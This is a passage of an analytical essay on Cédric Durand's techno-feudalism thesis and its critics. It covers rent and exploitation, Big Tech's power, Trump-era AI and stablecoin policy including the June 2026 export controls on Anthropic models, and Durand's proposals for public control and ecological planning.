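Rikap explains more specifically how a few firms could slow growth for everyone. Innovations usually raise growth as other firms copy, adapt and learn from them. Intellectual monopolies interrupt this by keeping the knowledge to themselves. She examined Microsoft's research from 2012 to 2021 and found that the company wrote 13,343 of its 15,170 scientific publications with outside co-authors, but shared ownership of only 518 of its 35,233 patents.

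This striking contrast doesn't show that Microsoft took its co-authors' inventions. Many papers never lead to a patent, and many of the patents may be unrelated to the joint papers. Her explanation also doesn't require feudalism, since a capitalist firm has good reason to keep a profitable secret.

### A cut of the surplus, or all of it

Sterenn Lebayle and Nicolas Pinsard objected in 2021 that Durand confuses two kinds of rent, and Delamangue has since restated the argument. Feudal rent was itself the exploitation, since a lord took labour or crops from the peasant and nobody else had already profited from that work. Under capitalism, employers first obtain a surplus from their workers, and rent is a deduction from that surplus.

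Abolishing the rent would change more for a feudal peasant than for workers whose products are sold on Amazon. A peasant who no longer owed anything to a lord would keep the whole harvest. If Amazon stopped charging commission on a lamp, the lamp company would keep more of the price, but the workers who made the lamp would still work for the same wage.

Delamangue also thinks Durand treats platforms too much like land. A landowner can charge rent indefinitely, but a monopoly based on a patent or a technical lead can disappear, so firms have to keep investing to maintain it. Delamangue cites a French study in which Big Tech accounted for nearly 15 per cent of all American research and development spending. Durand never denied that these companies invest, and the figure can't show whether they do so to produce more or to control more, because national accounts count both as research.

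Lebayle and Pinsard's objection is harder for Durand to answer, since his own definition treats much of rent as a share of somebody else's surplus. He can reply that this share has become so large that it changes how the whole economy behaves. That would be an important change, but it isn't the relationship between lord and peasant. Rikap shows how higher rents can lead to harsher exploitation of wage labour under capitalism. Suppliers that lose income to a dominant firm often try to recover it by squeezing their own workers, as in the sweatshops that assemble electronics.

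### Has capitalism already ended?

Rikap replies to Morozov that this is "certainly not" capitalism as usual. Innovators used to have an advantage only until others caught up, but the largest firms have found ways to make it permanent. But she also says that the exploitation of labour remains, and she calls a company like Microsoft a "proactive rentier" because it would lose its position if it stopped investing. This description fits the evidence better than that of an idle lord, and it doesn't require a new mode of production.

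Varoufakis goes much further and says we have moved beyond capitalism. In the interview he argues that Amazon takes up to 40 per cent of the price of a product, which leaves sellers almost nothing to reinvest. On a $40 lamp that would be $16, compared with $6 at the typical 15 per cent commission. Sellers who also pay for advertising and delivery could plausibly reach 40 per cent, though not all of it would be rent. Varoufakis accepts that conventional capitalist firms still produce all the surplus value, but he thinks these firms have become small relative to the rents others draw from them.

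Varoufakis's more recent position is closer to Morozov's than this suggests. In *Technofeudalism and the Future of Capitalism*, Varoufakis (2026) denies that we are returning to feudalism, says rents have always been part of capitalism, and compares Big Tech's drive to invest with Ford's. He also rejects the idea that data is the new land, arguing that if it were, a law giving people full rights over their data would be enough to end the system. For him, the new element is "cloud capital", machines built to change people's behaviour. He argues that Amazon isn't a market, because its algorithm decides which buyers and sellers meet, as Soviet planners once did.

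Durand also disputes Morozov's description of Google, because a commodity is something made for sale and nobody buys a search result. Morozov had already answered this in his 2022 essay, where he says that Google sells advertising. American Affairs notes that people in the 1950s said much the same about advertisers changing behaviour, and that French farmers were protesting against supermarkets' buying power as early as the 1960s. The comparison with Soviet planning is also strained, since sellers on Amazon generally set their own prices.

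Durand leaves the question open. He says the system will have changed when "appropriation exceeds capitalist exploitation", and he wonders whether it already has. He argues that the techno-feudal hypothesis is worth trying because little is lost if it fails, since the older Marxist criticisms of capitalism would still apply. Morozov objects that calling the worst practices feudal makes ordinary capitalism look better than it is.

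Taken literally, this threshold is odd, because rents, apart from what firms take directly from households, come out of the surplus that workers produce and so can't exceed it. Durand presumably means that rents would exceed the profit left to the firms that organise production. If workers produced a surplus of 100 and their employers kept 40, the other 60 would go to platforms, patent holders, lenders and landlords, and the economy would be past the threshold. All 100 would still come from wage labour, so Lebayle and Pinsard's objection would apply as much as before. Durand doesn't estimate where the real economy stands, and company accounts would be little help in doing so.

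## What does Durand fear from AI, and what would he do about it?

Durand judges whether a new system has arrived by who ends up with the surplus. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Durand has written at least as much about who governs. He fears that a few companies are taking over the work of public institutions and that AI will speed this up.

In *Fragile Leviathan?*, a New Left Review essay from the week after the inauguration, Durand writes that AI "colonizes" what Marx called the general intellect, a society's accumulated knowledge once it has become a productive force, as a machine is. Durand's phrase suits a language model quite well, since a company trains the model on text that millions of people wrote for other purposes and then sells access to the result.

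In *Le techno-féodalisme est un Léviathan de pacotille*, the longer French version of the essay, Durand argues that a few firms monopolise knowledge and, in doing so, centralise the algorithms that coordinate what people do. If no public body acts as a counterweight, the power to organise social life moves to those firms, giving them an exceptional and growing ability to influence how people behave. For example, a navigation company that tracks most of the phones in a city may know more about its roads than the city's engineers do. If most drivers follow its directions, the company effectively decides which side streets fill with cars.

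Durand's example of dependence is the computer failure of July 2024, which disrupted airports, hospitals and banks. He calls it Microsoft's blackout, although the cause was a faulty update that another company, CrowdStrike, sent to Windows computers. The failure shows how much these organisations rely on a few suppliers, but it does not show that those suppliers govern their customers.

The first step is less secure for AI than for search or maps. In French, Durand writes only of an "attempt" to centralise the general intellect, and he mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek as a challenge to Silicon Valley. DeepSeek has published its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. Durand might respond as he does about free software, which outsiders help write and anyone may use. The big companies can absorb this work into their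 own products because they own the infrastructure and complementary services. A hospital that ran DeepSeek's model on rented Amazon servers would still be paying Amazon, but it could move the model to another supplier, which it couldn't do with a model that only its owner can run.

Durand thinks the second step depends on politics rather than technology, and he gives China as the main exception. Its technology companies have grown as impressively as America's, but the state, which he calls a dictatorship, can generally make them follow its development goals. His Western example is Libra, a digital currency that Facebook wanted to offer its more than 2 billion users. By 2021 Congress, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had blocked it because they feared for financial stability and the dollar.

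### The evidence from 2025

Trump signed two executive orders on inauguration day that Durand considers revealing. One revoked a Biden order that required developers to share safety test results with the government if their AI systems posed risks to national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

Durand deals with existential threats in a few lines here. He notes a possible objection, that the industry often fails to keep its promises and so the threats in digital dystopias must be overstated too, but calls this meagre consolation. For him, the industry's intention to escape public supervision is what counts with the most disruptive technology of our time.

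He therefore has doubts about such threats, but his objection to the repeal doesn't depend on them. The comparison with promises also implies that the threats should be taken more seriously when promises are kept. At about the same time, he told Velásquez that we already knew what digital technologies could do and that they weren't going to change everything. AI has become far more capable since then, so this judgement now looks premature.

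The other order created the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, under Elon Musk. It took over an Obama-era office for connecting agencies' information systems and received access to all their unclassified data. Its first task was to help reform federal hiring, so that civil servants would be committed to "American ideals" and serve the executive branch loyally. Durand concludes that Musk and his machines had been put in charge of politically supervising the civil service.

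In his December 2025 reply to Morozov, Durand adds that the data-analysis company Palantir was winning more and more government contracts. He thinks these contracts and DOGE's work were bringing government and private data together under the companies' control. Executives from Meta, Palantir and OpenAI had joined a special army body while keeping their jobs. He sees this as a sign that Silicon Valley was gaining influence over defence budgets and military planning.

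This shows that the companies had remarkable access, but not that they were in command. The hiring plan required loyalty to the executive branch, so it mainly benefited the president. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025, and within days Trump publicly threatened to cancel his companies' federal contracts. The government can drop Palantir too, unless agencies can no longer do their work without it. Durand's theory predicts this kind of dependence, but he doesn't show that it had developed.

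### Company money

Durand considers currency the most significant development so far. The Trump administration has ruled out an official digital dollar and encourages stablecoins, which are privately issued digital money tied to an ordinary currency, usually through a promise to exchange each coin for a dollar. Durand says that Amazon, Walmart, Facebook and X were planning their own currencies. Because these companies already reach so many people, he finds it easy to imagine their money replacing official money. Central banks would then lose control of the financial system, and governments would have little room for economic policy.

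Suppose Amazon paid its sellers in its own coins and gave customers a discount for using them. Sellers could spend the coins on advertising and stock, and a good deal of trade would be settled on Amazon's books without going through a bank. Amazon would see every payment and could charge for it. But prices would still be in dollars, and the Federal Reserve's interest rates would still affect them. Durand's fear is more plausible for countries with weak currencies, whose citizens might prefer coins valued in dollars to local money. In that case, the United States would gain as well as Amazon.

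American law also restricts company currencies. The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, bars listed companies outside finance from issuing stablecoins unless the Treasury secretary and two leading bank regulators all agree. The rule applies to Amazon, Walmart and Facebook's owner Meta, though they can still work with a licensed issuer. Issuers must back their coins with cash, short-term American government debt and similar assets, so a popular stablecoin helps to finance the government. In *Book review*, Williams (November 2026) still described company currencies as an idea that several big firms had floated.

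### Nineteen days in June

The stablecoin law fits the rival interpretation of Trump's inauguration, that the billionaires came to show deference. In Jacobin's summary, the Republican Party had "domesticated" them, and Big Tech and the crypto industry served to strengthen American power.

The events of June 2026 fit it even better. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and customers began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). The restrictions had followed a Pentagon decision to flag Anthropic as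 a supply chain risk, and Zafar (2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*) says the government never explained them.

A government that can take a company's best products off the market without giving a reason is hardly that company's vassal. Durand had argued that Trump aimed to empower private interests rather than centralise state authority. Yet in the same month Trump issued an order for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see top AI models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare article calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Some of the oversight that Trump removed in January 2025 had therefore returned, with a weaker legal basis.

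Durand could say that pressure on a company that has fallen out of favour is not public supervision. A ruler who rewards friendly firms and punishes others blurs the boundary between economics and politics, which is part of what Durand means by "feudal". But that would make the president the lord, a role Durand gives to the platforms.

Durand's argument is stronger when he writes about what governments can do for themselves. The Commerce Department could forbid a model, but that didn't give any agency the staff or computers to replace one. The episode also supports his concern about countries outside the United States. A French company that relied on either model lost access to it because of a decision in Washington, and neither the company nor the French government had a say.

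### Why not break up Google?

Durand agrees with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, that Big Tech is dangerous, but he doubts that more competition is the best remedy. He told Velásquez that many small private firms may be better than a private monopoly nobody controls, but that a large monopoly under public control, or at least strict regulation, would be better still.

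His reason is that Google's services improve each other by sharing data, and Google makes its money from advertising across all of them. If regulators separated Gmail from Google Maps, each would need its own source of income. Durand expects that the services would become worse for users and more commercial.

He illustrates this with Android phones in Europe, which ask new users to choose a search engine from a list. By his account, companies bid for places on the list, and the four highest bidders in each country get them. The search engines that best protect privacy earn the least from their users, so they are outbid. DuckDuckGo, one of these search engines, said this left it with no chance.

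Durand described the auction in early 2025 as if it were still running, but Google had made the list free to join in 2021, under pressure from the European Commission. The example still shows that a badly designed market can shut out the services some users most want, and that a regulator can fix such a market without taking anything into public ownership.

One difficulty with public ownership is that a state-owned Google would hold people's emails, searches and journeys. Durand was alarmed when Musk's office, DOGE, gained access to data that the government already had. He proposes treating data somewhat like a national archive, with a commission that would grant access for research, public projects or even business under specific licences. This is a sensible safeguard if the government respects it, but DOGE got its access through an order the president signed on his first day in office.

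Durand accepts that it makes no sense to "nationalise Google in France", because the company is based elsewhere. France could still require an operating licence that gives it the right to supervise the company. It could also hold companies criminally liable for harm their algorithms cause, such as traffic jams or depression in teenagers, without understanding how each algorithm works. But prosecutors would have to prove that the algorithm caused the harm, which would be very difficult for depression.

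Another tool is the golden share, which gives a government a veto on a company's board. China uses it, and Durand thinks the United States could too, though it would do little for France or Latin America. But in his latest book, as Delamangue quotes it, he says state representatives should at least sit on Big Tech's boards if the companies can't be nationalised.

Durand's main proposal for countries without technology giants of their own is a "non-aligned digital policy", a name that recalls the states that refused to join either side in the Cold War. These countries would restrict American companies' access to their markets and develop alternatives together. In the French version of the essay, he adds that the equivalent policy inside the United States would be to dismantle the companies. This is hard to reconcile with his preference for large public monopolies.

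Durand would eventually like an international body, similar to the Universal Postal Union, to provide basic computing power, addresses and search. He admits this may sound utopian. Brazil is already developing public data services, but he thinks even a country of its size will struggle to catch up with the leaders.

### AI under a plan

Durand (2026), in *Beyond Technofeudalism*, argues that digital technology can help emancipate people and deal with the ecological crisis. In the title of the French original, published in February 2025, he asks whether we must do without digital technology to save the planet. His alternative, "cyber-ecosocialism", would keep powerful technologies such as AI but direct them towards social and environmental goals. Williams quotes his definition of planning: "set a goal, and then organise the means to achieve it".

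Durand had already worked on planning with the sociologist Razmig Keucheyan. Wakim (2024) reviews their book *Comment bifurquer* under the same title and describes it as an attempt to design ecological planning compatible with the planet's limits. Durand mainly wants to plan investment. After the Second World War, France and South Korea taxed profits heavily and controlled which projects could get credit. Durand argues that this kind of planning leaves room for innovation. For example, a planner could ask for a production line for high-end sports fabrics, and the producers would still choose the fabrics and machines.

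A planner also has to find out what people need. Durand draws here on the Austrian economist and philosopher Otto Neurath, who thought that some knowledge appears only when it is centralised and some only locally. A country's total emissions are an example of the first kind, and a village's need for a later bus is an example of the second. Grevet, in *Critique des verticalismes numériques et pistes pour une alternative*, explains how Durand would combine the two. Citizens would first debate what kind of development they want, with digital tools gathering scattered information for them. Algorithms would then do the calculations. Durand also wants a permanent inventory of the state of ecosystems, and Grevet agrees.

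Grevet is much less happy with Durand's use of Temu, a Chinese shopping site, as an example of how to learn what people need. Temu lowers the price of a product as more of a buyer's friends join the purchase. Grevet objects that it encourages as much consumption as possible and ignores the people who make the goods and their need for decent work. He considers Durand's whole approach too top-down. He would give employees the power to make decisions in their own companies and let workplaces help draft the plan from the start.

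This is a serious criticism, because Durand complains that platforms make people depend on each other more and give them less say, and an official planning system could do the same. He and Keucheyan warn of a "dictatorship over needs", in which bureaucrats decide what people require, as in the Soviet Union. Yet they also propose a norm of one computer per household, even though a household can be one person or a family of six. The proposal surprised a reviewer for Attac France.

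Williams finds little detail in the new book about what a cyber-ecosocialist future would look like. Durand does say that people will have to decide where digital technology is useful and where it is frivolous or harmful, partly because using it everywhere would do too much ecological damage. He gives a modest precedent from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Netflix agreed with the European Commission to use less bandwidth so that people working from home would have enough.

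### An alliance with employers

To carry out this programme, Durand proposes an "anti-techno-feudal front" that would extend beyond the left to other democratic forces and to businesses in conflict with Big Tech. He borrows the reasoning from Mao Zedong's *On Contradiction* (1937), which argued that when a foreign power attacks a country, its social classes can unite for a time and put their own conflicts second. Durand still sees the conflict between capital and labour as fundamental, but thinks the left may have to defeat American Big Tech before it can win that conflict.

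These ideas have an audience in French politics. Delamangue reports that Durand holds the economics chair at the Institut La Boétie, the think tank of La France insoumise. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the movement's leader, calls Durand one of its key intellectual references and has taken up the call for a non-aligned digital movement.

In October 2025 the philosopher Frédéric Lordon asked whether La France insoumise deserved to call itself anticapitalist. Novak (2026), in *Is France Unbowed Anticapitalist?*, sums up his answer as "not yet, and perhaps not seriously". Lordon has a similar objection to Durand. He fears that the techno-feudal hypothesis lets the left avoid a break with capitalism itself, according to the editors' introduction to Durand's *Où le numérique nous emmène-t-il ?*.

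Delamangue objects that an alliance with employers means suspending the struggle against them, and he wonders for how long. He asks whether Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury group LVMH, is now supposed to be on the left's side. The plan reminds him of the 1970s, when the French Communist Party wanted to concentrate on breaking up monopolies. He also objects to putting the state in charge, because he thinks a capitalist state supports capital accumulation and weakens workers' ability to organise.

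Durand argues that the left must act quickly against the technology giants. Unless someone does, he writes, political institutions will soon be irrelevant and the anticapitalist left will have no strategic options.

In the New Left Review essay, Durand concedes that it is hard to tell which businesses would join the front, because companies own parts of each other across industries and countries. Experts could also take over the development of alternatives and exclude everyone else. In the French version, he therefore calls for popular control over the resources and for institutions that can check the administration.

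Durand's more awkward concession is that domestic capitalists have often preferred to live on rents and public money instead of building new industries. A protected French cloud company could charge hospitals more than Amazon did. The front would have replaced a foreign rentier with a local one, much as Delamangue would expect.

Durand's case for urgency also assumes that states will soon lose their power over these companies, but the American government showed in June 2026 that it still had plenty. If governments can still compel the companies, the left has more time than Durand suggests and less need to ally with employers. But the licences and strict regulation he proposes also become more realistic, and he told Velásquez that large states still had the means to take back control. His warning is more convincing for smaller countries, which can't make an American company do much and may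 find it harder each year to stop using its services.
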